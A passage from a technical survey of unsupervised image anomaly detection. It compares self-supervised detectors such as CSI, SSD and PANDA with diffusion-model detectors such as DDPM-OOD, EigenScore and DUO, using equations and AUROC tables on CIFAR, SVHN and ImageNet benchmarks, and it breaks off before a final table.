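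−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls as z becomes more similar to its partner and less similar to the other copies.

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) adapted this training to anomaly detection. Earlier work had found that rotation could harm contrastive learning when the network had to treat a rotated copy as equivalent to the original. CSI instead trains the network to push the representations of the two apart, as if they were different photographs, and to predict which rotation was applied.

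The basic score multiplies the new image's similarity to its nearest training image by the length of its own vector:

s(x) = maxₘ sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖.

Length is useful because training tends to lengthen the vectors of normal images. The full method sums this score over the four rotations and includes the rotation classifier's outputs.

CSI averaged 0.943 on CIFAR-10, 0.896 on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.916 on the 30 ImageNet classes. Plain contrastive learning reached 0.879 on CIFAR-10. Treating rotated copies as equivalent lowered this to 0.765, while CSI's full treatment of rotation raised it to 0.943. The effect of a transformation therefore depends on how the network is trained to treat it.

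Tack and colleagues also retrained the older methods with the network they used for CSI. Rotation prediction's score rose from 0.833 to 0.884, while GOAD's fell from 0.882 to 0.851. Changing the network reversed their order, so a lead of a few points between self-supervised detectors may have little to do with the methods themselves. The 20-point leads over older baselines are harder to explain this way, though Golan and El-Yaniv did not give every baseline the same network either.

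SSD, the detector of Sehwag and colleagues, needs no rotations. It trains a network by ordinary contrastive learning and then measures how far a new image's feature vector z lies from the average vector μ of the training images:

s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training vectors. This quantity, the squared Mahalanobis distance, measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. It ranks images exactly as the density of a Gaussian fitted to the features would, so SSD is another very simple density model on a learned representation. It averaged 0.900 on the one-vs-rest CIFAR-10 test.

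### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, in both directions

The near-OOD test on which the corrected likelihoods failed is a better measure of progress than the house-number test. The table gives the AUROCs that Sehwag and colleagues collected for this test, in both directions, for detectors that use no class labels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 anomalous | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 anomalous |
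|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.513 | 0.514 |
| VAE | 0.528 | 0.471 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.524 | – |
| Deep SVDD | 0.521 | 0.514 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.812 | 0.501 |
| CSI | 0.892 | – |
| SSD | 0.906 | 0.696 |

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the self-supervised detectors were far ahead. In tests by Schirrmeister and colleagues, the best corrected likelihood, a ratio between two Glow models, reached 0.668. Tack and colleagues quote 0.736 for Glow with the image-complexity correction, but that figure comes from the original evaluation, which Schirrmeister and colleagues criticised. SSD beats even the higher figure by 17 points.

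When the datasets were swapped, rotation prediction did no better than guessing, and SSD lost 21 points. The ratio between Glow models also dropped, to 0.528, so SSD still led it by about 17 points. Tack and colleagues did not report a CSI result with the datasets swapped.

The drop probably occurred because CIFAR-100 contains 100 kinds of object. A detector trained on it has to accept a wide range of images as normal, including pickup trucks, buses and many mammals, yet still reject the trucks, cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. The same weakness appeared when Golan and El-Yaniv used varied groups of animals as the normal class.

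Sehwag and colleagues also trained the same network with human labels and scored images with the same distance. The AUROC was again 0.906 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, but 0.553 in the reverse direction, so labels did not help this score. They helped more in a standard method that uses a classifier's confidence, which reached 0.898 and 0.780 respectively. Self-supervision had therefore matched labelled training with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, but not in the reverse direction.

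### Pretrained features

All these detectors learn their features from the normal images alone. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues questioned this approach in *PANDA* (2020), because engineers in other areas of computer vision routinely start from a network trained on a large outside dataset. Their simplest detector takes a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and scores a new image by its average distance from the nearest normal images in feature space. It needs no pretext task and no training on the normal images.

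PANDA then adapts the network by pulling the features of normal images towards their centre c, with the loss

Σ ‖ψ(x) − c‖²,

where ψ(x) is the feature vector. This is the loss used in Deep SVDD, and it carries the same risk of collapse. Reiss and colleagues found that stopping early was enough to prevent this, after 15 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. Another version of PANDA penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the original ImageNet task.

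PANDA averaged 0.962 on the one-vs-rest CIFAR-10 test. Reiss and colleagues compare this with 0.901 for rotation and shift prediction, but CSI had already reached 0.943 without outside data. Pretraining therefore improved on the best detector trained from scratch by about two points rather than six.

PANDA is not strictly self-supervised, because its network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs that people had labelled. ImageNet also contains many animals and vehicles, so the network has already learned about objects that serve as anomalies in the CIFAR-10 test. Reiss and colleagues still conclude that pretrained features are preferable to rotation-based ones for most practical purposes.

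### Does the choice of transformation give away the answer?

In early experiments, Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness of images, but dropped these transformations because they made the results worse. This is ordinary engineering, but a real user has no labelled anomalies to test against and could not have chosen this way.

Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) made this concern a general criticism in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*. They regard the transformed images as artificial anomalies. The detector does well if these resemble the real anomalies; otherwise, it may do worse than one without self-supervision. Researchers who choose transformations to suit a benchmark are therefore using knowledge of its anomalies, which Yoo and colleagues say creates an illusion of success.

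They tested the idea with three detectors on 420 tasks. In 360 of these, one class of a dataset was normal and another was anomalous. In the other 60, they made anomalies from normal images by erasing a patch, flipping the image or inverting its colours. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for the detector that, like Golan and El-Yaniv's, predicts which transformation was applied to an image.

| Transformation used in training | Erased patch | Flipped image | Inverted colours | Different object class |
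|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a patch | 0.797 | 0.503 | 0.508 | 0.505 |
| Flipping | 0.639 | 0.959 | 0.836 | 0.780 |
| Inverting colours | 0.645 | 0.717 | 0.994 | 0.753 |
| Golan and El-Yaniv's set | 0.760 | 0.944 | 0.881 | 0.863 |

For each artificial anomaly, the best training transformation was the one that had produced it. A network trained to recognise erased patches did no better than guessing at finding unfamiliar objects. Patch size also mattered in a detector that learns to restore altered images. The erased patches in the anomalies averaged about a fifth of the image's width. Training with patches of that size helped, but training with patches wider than about 60% of the image gave worse results than no erasing.

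Rotation prediction was the best choice for CIFAR-10 but not for industrial defects such as scratched wood and cracked glass. Yoo and colleagues cite an earlier study of such defects in which rotation prediction averaged 0.731, while training the network to notice a small piece of an image pasted somewhere else gave 0.909.

In *Self-Supervision for Tackling Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Akoglu and Yoo (2023) call the practice "augmentation fishing" and compare it to p-value hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. Outlier exposure is open to the same objection, because the user has to choose a collection of outliers.

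The criticism fits the density-ratio argument, because choosing transformations resembles choosing q, the assumed distribution of anomalies. Rotated photographs are probably a much better guess at what unfamiliar objects look like than coloured static, which is the implicit guess in scoring by pixel likelihood. Part of the self-supervised lead may therefore come from a better assumption about anomalies, which generative detectors could also use.

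One defence is that the knowledge involved is quite general. In the 360 tasks with different object classes, Yoo and colleagues themselves found that rotation and flipping most improved the two detectors they could compare with a version without self-supervision. A user who knows only that the anomalies will be unfamiliar objects can reasonably choose rotation. Golan and El-Yaniv also used the same transformations for all four datasets. This defence does not help a user who doesn't know whether to expect a new object or a scratch.

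Tack and colleagues proposed a way to choose the transformation without any anomalies. They train a plain contrastive network on normal images, measure how well it separates transformed images from untransformed ones, and use the transformation that is easiest to detect. On CIFAR-10 this is rotation, which was also the best choice for CSI. On a dataset of textures, which look much the same at any angle, added noise was easier to detect than rotation and also gave better results. The ranking was less reliable further down, where erasing a patch came third of six by ease of detection but fifth in performance.

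The rule uses only normal images, so it would give the same transformation whether the anomalies were scratches or foreign objects. Zhang and colleagues proved that every detector fails on some distribution of anomalies, so no rule of this kind can be right in all cases.

Akoglu and Yoo recommend using unlabelled test data instead. Many users already have a large batch of images to search for anomalies, such as a database of medical scans. They can choose the transformation that makes the training images and their altered copies, taken together, look most like that batch. *DSV*, a paper by Yoo and others, uses this idea to define a measure for choosing between trained detectors. The measure outperformed a wide range of alternatives on 21 tasks. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) tunes the transformations on a mixture of unlabelled normal and anomalous images. These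 methods answer the objection about hidden knowledge, but they need a batch that already contains the relevant anomalies, which a factory waiting for its first defect of a new type doesn't have.

### Content or low-level statistics?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rotation prediction forces a network to learn shape. The texture of a zebra's coat is enough to identify the animal, but it does not show whether the zebra is upside down. Golan and El-Yaniv provide more direct evidence. They trained a classifier on the digit 3, then repeatedly changed the pixels of an image of a 0 to make it look more normal to the detector. The 0 gradually came to resemble a 3, while images of a 3 hardly changed under the same procedure. The detector had evidently learned something about the digit's shape, although images of white digits on a black background contain little else to learn.

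For photographs, the strongest evidence is the result on cats and dogs. Detectors based on pixels or reconstruction could not separate the two sets, which have similar backgrounds and colours.

Other results suggest that low-level cues contribute. Two popular sources of anomalies for CIFAR-10 consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left artefacts in these images, so they made new versions without them. On the new versions, the AUROC of rotation prediction fell from 0.892 to 0.777 for one set and from 0.905 to 0.832 for the other. CSI lost seven and four points, so both detectors had apparently been responding partly to the artefacts.

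Contrastive learning also depends on the designer removing easy cues, because the pretext task alone does not guarantee that the network learns content. When Tack and colleagues stopped changing the colours of the copies, the average on one-vs-rest CIFAR-10 fell from 0.879 to 0.788. Without cropping, it fell to 0.557. This is probably because the network can easily match two copies with the same colours and layout without recognising what they show.

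The background of an image also affects which anomalies a detector catches. Yoo and colleagues trained a detector on airplanes, with rotated airplanes as artificial anomalies. It improved on average but got worse at flagging automobiles and trucks, which had been easy to detect without self-supervision. They attribute this to the background. Automobiles and trucks usually stand on the ground, which sets them apart from airplanes. But rotated airplanes still have sky around them, so they teach the detector to look for other differences.

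Sehwag and colleagues found that features better suited to classification also detected anomalies better. When they varied the temperature in contrastive training, the accuracy of a classifier built on the features rose from 70.8% to 90.5%, and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.667 to 0.895. But Tack and colleagues found that CSI's features gave a classification accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 90.5% for plain contrastive learning, even though CSI was clearly the better detector. Its extra advantage must come from something other than information about object classes. None of these experiments separates what a picture shows from its low-level statistics as cleanly as Schirrmeister and colleagues did for Glow.

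## Do diffusion models detect anomalies better than older generative models?

The generative models that fell behind self-supervised detectors were mainly flows, autoregressive models and VAEs. Diffusion models have since overtaken these older models at generating images, and from 2022 researchers also built detectors on diffusion models. Most of these detectors don't use the likelihood, because a network trained to remove noise provides several other signals.

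### Learning to remove noise

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a normal image x and adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel value. It gives the result, y = x + σz, to a network called the denoiser, which has to recover x. Training minimises the average squared error

E‖x − D(y)‖².

Given a noisy image y, one network learns to predict the clean image at every noise level, from faint grain to almost pure static. Some versions predict the noise z instead, which is equivalent because y is known.

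Many clean images x could have produced the same noisy image y. The output with the lowest average squared error is the mean of these candidates, weighted by their probability given y, so an ideal denoiser computes D(y) = E[x | y]. This mean is sharp under light noise, when the candidates are nearly identical, and blurry under heavy noise, when they differ a lot.

The denoiser also contains information about the density. Let p_σ be the density of normal images after noise of strength σ has been added. Tweedie's formula states that

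D(y) = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y).

The gradient ∇log p_σ(y) points in the direction that raises the noisy density fastest, so the denoiser moves an image towards more probable ones. The formula holds because p_σ is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each normal image x. The log of a single bump has slope (x − y)/σ² at y, and averaging this over the images that could have produced y gives (E[x | y] − y)/σ².

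For example, suppose the normal data follow a standard bell curve and σ = 1. The noisy data then have variance 2, and the gradient of their log density is −y/2. At y = 2 the gradient is −1, so the denoiser outputs 1.

Learning the gradient of the log-density avoids the intractable normalizing integral that makes densities hard to model, because multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change this gradient. Researchers often call the gradient "the score", which is unrelated to an anomaly score.

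### The likelihood bound

A diffusion model also gives a bound on the likelihood. The noisy versions of an image play the role of the hidden code in a VAE, so the same kind of lower bound applies. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, describe how it reduces to errors in predicting the noise. Apart from a constant, the bound on −log p(x) is

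Σₜ wₜ E‖z − ẑₜ‖²,

where ẑₜ is the network's prediction at noise level t and wₜ is a weight. The sum often runs over 1,000 noise levels.

This likelihood fails in much the same way as those of older models. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and used the likelihood bound to detect SVHN house numbers. The AUROC was 0.091, almost the same as the 0.088 that Schirrmeister and colleagues found for Glow. With CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, it was 0.521, against 0.517 for Glow. When house numbers were the normal data and CIFAR-10 images were the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.990, the same asymmetry seen in older models.

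Goodier and Campbell trace the problem to the low noise levels. Faint noise is easy to detect in a smooth image, so smooth images produce small errors at these levels, normal or not. Their fix subtracts the average error over all noise levels from the average error over the low ones. The low levels then serve as the second model in a likelihood ratio, with no extra training. With Fashion-MNIST as the normal data, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits rose from 0.784 to 1.000.

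They also report 0.941 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 before the correction. This is hard to reconcile with their plot, where house numbers have lower average errors than CIFAR-10 photographs at every noise level.

Subtracting the length of the compressed image file works no better for diffusion models than it did for Glow. Heng and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers against CIFAR-10 to 0.921, but lowered it for detecting CIFAR-10 images against house numbers from 0.990 to 0.080.

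### Rebuilding the image

Järve and colleagues note that most detectors based on diffusion models have used reconstruction instead. With an autoencoder, the length of the compressed code has to suit the data. If the code is too short, the model rebuilds even normal images badly; if it is too long, the model rebuilds even anomalies well. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) point out that a diffusion model can use noise, rather than a short code, to limit how much information about the original remains. More noise leaves less information, and the user can change the amount after training.

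DDPM-OOD adds noise to the test image at 100 levels and rebuilds the image from each. It compares each rebuilt image with the original using both squared pixel error and a perceptual distance called LPIPS. It then standardises the 200 results using normal images and averages them.

DDPM-OOD uses a diffusion model to reconstruct each image, then measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it reached an AUROC of 0.979 for house numbers, but only 0.402 when it measured the difference with squared error alone. Most of its success came from LPIPS, which compares images using features from AlexNet, a separate classifier trained on labelled photographs.

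Upside-down photographs are a better test of whether a method responds to an image's content, and Glow's likelihood had barely beaten guessing on them. DDPM-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.632 on flipped CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.510 for density-of-states estimation with Glow. For medical images, Graham and colleagues trained DDPM-OOD on one type of scan or X-ray at a time, such as chest X-rays, and treated five other types as anomalies. Its AUROC never fell below 0.993, while density of states dropped as low as 0.765. These types look very different from one another, so the results are weak evidence that DDPM-OOD can find a tumour.

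The full procedure requires 5,050 network evaluations per image. Rebuilding each image from 25 noise levels instead of 100 cut this to 1,225 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.6 points on average.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (2023) introduces LMD ("lift, map, detect"), a detector that removes part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. The diffusion model fills the gap, and the anomaly score is the LPIPS distance between the original and the completed image. A model trained on faces should complete a face plausibly but put something face-like into a picture of a house number, so the house number should get a higher score. LMD repeats this process many times, which takes about 10,000 network evaluations per image.

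### The path from image to noise

A diffusion model can turn an image into pure noise along a smooth, deterministic path, and the network's noise prediction at each step gives the path's direction. DiffPath, a detector by Heng and colleagues, measures how fast the image changes along this path and how sharply the path bends, without reconstructing the image. It estimates the bend from the difference between successive noise predictions.

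These quantities can be higher or lower for anomalies than for normal images. DiffPath therefore flags images whose values are rare among normal ones, as density-of-states estimation does with its own statistics.

The total curvature of an image's diffusion path can't distinguish the image from its negative, because changing the sign of every pixel value mirrors the path without changing its total curvature. The version that used only this number scored exactly 0.500 at telling CIFAR-10 images from their negatives. A six-number version that keeps track of signs scored 0.994.

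DiffPath needs only ten network evaluations, and the same diffusion model can be used for any normal dataset. It averaged 0.931 over 12 dataset pairs with a model trained on CelebA faces and 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet. However, the two versions reached only 0.590 and 0.580, respectively, on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

Heng and colleagues also found a serious testing error that others could easily make. Their ImageNet model takes 64 × 64 pixel images, so they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images, which blurred them. The CelebA faces didn't need enlarging, and DiffPath separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.999. When they shrank the faces to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so that both datasets were equally blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

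Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a general argument against relying on a single anomaly score. They extend the theorem of Zhang and colleagues to show that two different kinds of anomaly can both produce the same distribution of scores as normal data. Their detector, DISC, keeps several measures of similarity at many noise levels, partly to distinguish corrupted photographs from unfamiliar objects. The same argument applies to a list of numbers if different images can produce the same list, so extra measures reduce the blind spots but can't remove them all.

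### Gradient against curvature

*SCOPED* (2025) combines the size of the gradient and the curvature of the log density. By a standard identity, the squared length of the gradient, averaged over a distribution's own samples, equals the average curvature with its sign reversed. For a standard bell curve, the log density has gradient −x and curvature −1. The squared gradient, x², averages 1 over normal data, which matches the identity. Over anomalies with mean 0 and variance 4, it averages 4 while the curvature is still −1, so the two no longer match.

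SCOPED turns this comparison into a single statistic. It needs about a tenth as many network evaluations as most competing diffusion detectors, and it can run them all in parallel.

### Posterior covariance

*EigenScore*, published in October 2025, uses the spread of the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, expect the spread to be larger for anomalies, because the denoiser is less certain what it is looking at. The spread is described by the posterior covariance, and another classical identity connects it to the denoiser:

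Cov[x | y] = σ² ∂D/∂y.

The derivative measures how much the denoiser's output changes when its input y changes slightly. If two very different clean images are about equally plausible given y, a small change in y can shift the output a long way from one towards the other.

The full covariance matrix of a small colour image has more than nine million entries. EigenScore estimates only its three largest eigenvalues, which measure the spread in the directions where it is greatest. At several noise levels, it nudges the noisy image back and forth and compares the outputs to estimate these eigenvalues. The anomaly score is the sum of the eigenvalues, standardised on normal images.

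EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.884 on a near-OOD test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. The other diffusion detectors in the comparison scored between 0.55 and 0.62. EigenScore improved on them by a large margin, but it needed about 7,000 network evaluations per image.

The theory behind it is weaker than the result. Shoushtari and colleagues prove that a denoiser trained on normal images does worse on anomalies than one trained on those anomalies. This doesn't establish their claim that denoising error is guaranteed to be larger, on average, for anomalies than for normal images, because the first denoiser's error on normal images could be larger still. In their experiments, denoising error alone averaged 0.652 over 12 dataset pairs, compared with 0.834 for the eigenvalues.

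### Why anomalies can be easier to rebuild

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, supply the missing comparison. Let D_p be the ideal denoiser for normal images and D_q the ideal denoiser for the anomalies. For an anomaly x, the error of the normal denoiser splits into two parts:

x − D_p(y) = [x − D_q(y)] + [D_q(y) − D_p(y)].

When we square this and average, the cross term vanishes, because the errors of an ideal denoiser average to zero for every y. By Tweedie's formula, the second bracket is σ² times the difference between the two gradients. Subtracting the error on normal images gives

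error on anomalies − error on normal images = (V_q − V_p) + σ⁴ E‖∇log p_σ(y) − ∇log q_σ(y)‖².

V_p is the average error that remains when normal images are denoised by their own ideal denoiser, and V_q is the same quantity for anomalies. The difference V_q − V_p is negative if anomalies are easier to denoise than normal images. The last term measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. If V_q − V_p is negative and larger in size than the last term, anomalies have a lower reconstruction error on average than normal images, which is the wrong order for detecting them.

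Javid and colleagues used trained networks to estimate both terms, with house numbers as the anomalies and CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage. Reconstruction error alone gave AUROCs of 0.148 and 0.122.

Denoising error can fail in much the same way as likelihood, as a Gaussian example shows. Suppose normal data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise has standard deviation σ = 1. The ideal denoiser then maps a noisy input y to y/2. For data with mean 0 and variance v, its average squared error is (v + 1)/4, which is 0.50 for normal data and 0.31 for anomalies with variance 0.25. Data with less variance have lower error, just as they had higher likelihood in the analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues.

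Variance is not the only way for this to happen. Suppose normal points lie at −1 and +1, equally often, and an anomaly lies at 0. The ideal denoiser for the normal points is

D(y) = tanh(y/σ²),

and the posterior variance, which measures its uncertainty between −1 and +1, is 1 − D(y)². The table gives averages over the noise.

| Noise level | Squared error, normal points | Squared error, anomaly | Posterior variance, normal points | Posterior variance, anomaly |
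|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| σ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Under light noise, a normal point usually stays on its own side of 0, so the denoiser puts it back almost exactly. The anomaly falls on one side or the other, and the denoiser pulls it towards −1 or +1, so both measures flag it.

Heavy noise hides which side a point came from, so the denoiser outputs a value near 0. That value is far from the normal points but close to the anomaly, so the denoiser reconstructs the anomaly best. In the split, a denoiser for the anomaly would always output 0 and make no error, so V_q − V_p is −0.80, and the mismatch term adds only 0.17.

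The posterior variance still ranks the anomaly higher, because noisy copies of the anomaly fall more often near 0, where the denoiser's estimate is least certain, but the difference is small under heavy noise.

Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this result for normal data on two parallel sheets, with anomalies on the sheet halfway between them. Posterior variance ranks anomalies above normal data at every noise level, while reconstruction error does so only when the noise is small compared with the distance between the sheets.

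The result depends on the anomalies lying in the gap. If the anomaly in the example were at 5, the posterior would put most of its probability on +1, so its variance would be low. Reconstruction error would catch this anomaly, because the denoiser never outputs more than 1 and the squared error is at least 16. Combining the two signals is useful because each catches anomalies that the other misses.

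### How DUO works

DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly a layer inside the denoiser responds to small changes in the input. EigenScore measures the response of the denoiser's output, but DUO uses an inner layer because later layers can weaken or cancel a response before it reaches the output. When house numbers were the anomalies, Javid and colleagues found that inner layers were clearly more sensitive for the anomalies than for normal images, while the output was about equally sensitive for both or less sensitive for the anomalies.

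The detector adds noise to the test image and nudges the result in 32 random directions. If φ(y) is the list of features in the chosen layer, the response to a nudge of size δ in direction v is

r = [φ(y + δv) − φ(y − δv)] / 2δ.

DUO stacks the 32 responses as the rows of a matrix R and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of RRᵀ. The sum is large if the features respond strongly in a few directions. The detector repeats this at three noise levels, which takes 3 × 32 × 2 = 192 network evaluations. Measuring reconstruction error at five noise levels adds five more, for a total of 197.

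The user has to choose the layer and the noise levels without seeing any anomalies. DUO takes 500 normal images, rotates them or flips them upside down, and selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. It then selects the three of five noise levels at which the sensitivity of unaltered normal images varies least relative to its average.

Finally, DUO standardises both signals on the normal images and combines them:

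S = γ · reconstruction + (1 − γ) · sensitivity.

The weight γ depends on how far each signal shifts when images are rotated or flipped, and on how the signals are correlated on normal images. On CIFAR-10, rotating or flipping images raised sensitivity by 2.6 standard deviations and reconstruction error by only 0.4, so γ was 0.21. On CelebA, γ was 0.51.

DUO uses the rotated images as stand-in anomalies, so a milder form of Yoo and colleagues' objection to self-supervised detectors applies to it. Its settings will suit real anomalies only if those anomalies affect the network roughly as rotations do.

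### Results

Javid and colleagues compared the detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, treating each dataset in turn as normal and the other three as anomalous. The table gives the average AUROC over all 12 pairs and the AUROC for four individual pairs, with the normal dataset listed first.

| Detector | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, CelebA | Network evaluations |
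|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPED | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.553 | 0.446 | 0.821 | – |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.595 | 10,000 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.887 | 10 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.496 | 350 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.427 | 7,000 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.544 | 197 |

Some of these figures differ from those in the original papers. Shoushtari and colleagues, for example, report an average of 0.869 for EigenScore.

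DUO has the best average by about six points, and on one A100 GPU it takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. But the two detectors are effectively tied on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, whichever dataset is treated as normal. Each test used 500 normal images and 500 anomalies, so the scores have a sampling error of one to two points. DUO's higher average comes from other dataset pairs, especially those with house numbers.

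Sensitivity accounts for most of DUO's performance. On its own it averaged 0.856, and reconstruction error on its own averaged 0.704.

DUO's worst result, an AUROC of 0.544, is for telling CelebA faces from the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100, which is easy for a person. Reconstruction error alone would have reached 0.697, but the rotated images led DUO to give more weight to sensitivity, which did no better than guessing on this pair. The AUROC rose to 0.769 when Javid and colleagues used some of the faces to choose the layer and noise levels, so the network contained a useful signal that selection on rotated images had missed. DiffPath's 0.887 on this pair isn't a fair target because its diffusion model was trained on CelebA and had already learned what the anomalies look like.

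On larger images, DUO did well against quite distinct anomalies. With a model trained on 256 × 256 pixel images of faces, it reached 0.999 for both animal faces and microscope images. With ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels as the normal data, it averaged 0.882 (0.952 for house numbers and 0.813 for textures), while EigenScore averaged 0.732. Neither the house numbers nor the textures are unfamiliar objects photographed in the style of ImageNet, so these results don't measure near-OOD detection on larger photographs.

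Javid and colleagues also used Tiny ImageNet as a near-OOD test. DUO scored 0.952 against CIFAR-10 and 0.855 against CIFAR-100, while DiffPath scored 0.993 and 0.995. DiffPath performs close to chance at separating the two CIFAR datasets, so it probably wasn't recognising unfamiliar objects here. Tiny ImageNet images have to be shrunk to match CIFAR, and DiffPath may have detected traces of the resizing.

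Whether these methods improve on older generative models depends on the dataset pair. Heng and colleagues list results for density of states with Glow on nine of the 12 pairs, with an average of 0.928. On the same nine pairs, DiffPath averages 0.918 in their table and DUO averages 0.969 in its own. Javid and colleagues list much lower figures for density of states, so the size of DUO's lead is uncertain. Even with Heng and colleagues' higher figures, more than four fifths of that lead comes from CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where DUO reaches 0.876 and density of states 0.571.

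Every corrected likelihood had failed on that pair. DUO and EigenScore are now within three points of SSD, the self-supervised detector that reached 0.906 on it. In the reverse direction, DUO scores 0.657, about four points below SSD's 0.696.

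## Can self-supervision be built into a generative detector?

DUO already uses a little self-supervision, because it relies on rotated images to choose which layer of the diffusion model to read. Other methods combine the two approaches more fully. Some fit a density model to learned features instead of pixels, some apply geometric transformations to an existing generator, some train a generator and a pretext task together, and some extract a density from a self-supervised encoder. Fitting a density to features gives by far the best results, but much of that may be due to the network that supplies the features.

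### Densities on a classifier's features

Flows had already done better on a classifier's features than on pixels. Järve and colleagues tried the same with a diffusion model, training it on the feature vectors that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes just before it outputs a class. The classifier had learned these features from human class labels for the normal images, so the experiment tests densities on features but not self-supervision.

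A diffusion model gives more than a bound on the likelihood if the detector follows the deterministic path from a feature vector z to pure noise. The path ends at a point z_T, and the log density of z is

log p(z) = log p_T(z_T) + ∫ div f(z_t, t) dt.

Here p_T is the Gaussian distribution of the noise, f gives the direction of the path at each moment, and div f measures how quickly neighbouring paths spread apart. The formula applies the stretching rule of normalising flows in many tiny steps. Its first term measures how close the path ends to the centre of the Gaussian. Järve and colleagues used the whole formula as one detector and the first term alone as another.

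With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the full density on features reached an AUROC of 0.933 for house numbers and 0.865 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.091 and 0.521 for a diffusion model's likelihood on pixels. Moving from pixels to features removed the inversion on house numbers and most of the failure on CIFAR-100.

The table compares several detectors on the same kind of features. Each number is an average over two sets of near-OOD anomalies. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 kinds of object.

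| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, full density | 0.873 | 0.762 | 0.522 |
| Diffusion model, first term only | 0.894 | 0.759 | 0.591 |
| Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.629 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.802 | 0.816 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model beat the Gaussian by 18 to 20 points, but the Gaussian was a weak baseline because it treated the features as uncorrelated. Nearest neighbours, which fits no density model, did better than the diffusion model on all three datasets.

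On ImageNet-200, the full density performed close to chance, and even the simple Gaussian did better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or poorly tuned. On CIFAR-100, the model gave unseen normal images lower densities than its training images, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting. A detector with this fault raises false alarms on normal images.

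They had more success on ImageNet-200 with a method that relies more on labels. It takes the classifier's five most likely classes for an image and tests how well the diffusion model predicts noise when conditioned on each one. If one class gives a clearly better prediction than the others, the image counts as normal. The method averaged 0.809, still slightly below nearest neighbours.

### Frozen self-supervised encoders

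Barkley and colleagues used DINOv3, a family of large encoders trained without human labels on a huge collection of images. They left the encoders unchanged and used the normal images only to train the detectors on top.

One detector, SSD, uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is in effect the density under a single Gaussian. Older versions fit a separate mean for each labelled class, but SSD's version needs no labels.

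The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features. It moves the comparison of gradient and curvature in SCOPED from pixels to representations:

T(z) = ‖∇log p_σ(z)‖² / κ(z).

Here p_σ is the density of the normal features after adding noise of strength σ, and κ(z) is the negative of its total curvature. ReSCOPED then fits a one-dimensional density to the values of T for normal images and flags images whose values are rare. The diffusion model takes about two minutes to train on one graphics card.

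If the features follow a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the two detectors' scores differ only by a constant factor. The gradient is −z and the total curvature is −d, so T = ‖z‖²/d, while the squared Mahalanobis distance is ‖z‖². However, ReSCOPED also flags unusually low values. On features with a more complicated distribution, ReSCOPED can respond to local structure that a single Gaussian misses.

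The next table gives AUROCs for three encoder sizes. The ImageNet-200 figures are averages over two sets of near-OOD anomalies, SSB-hard and NINCO.

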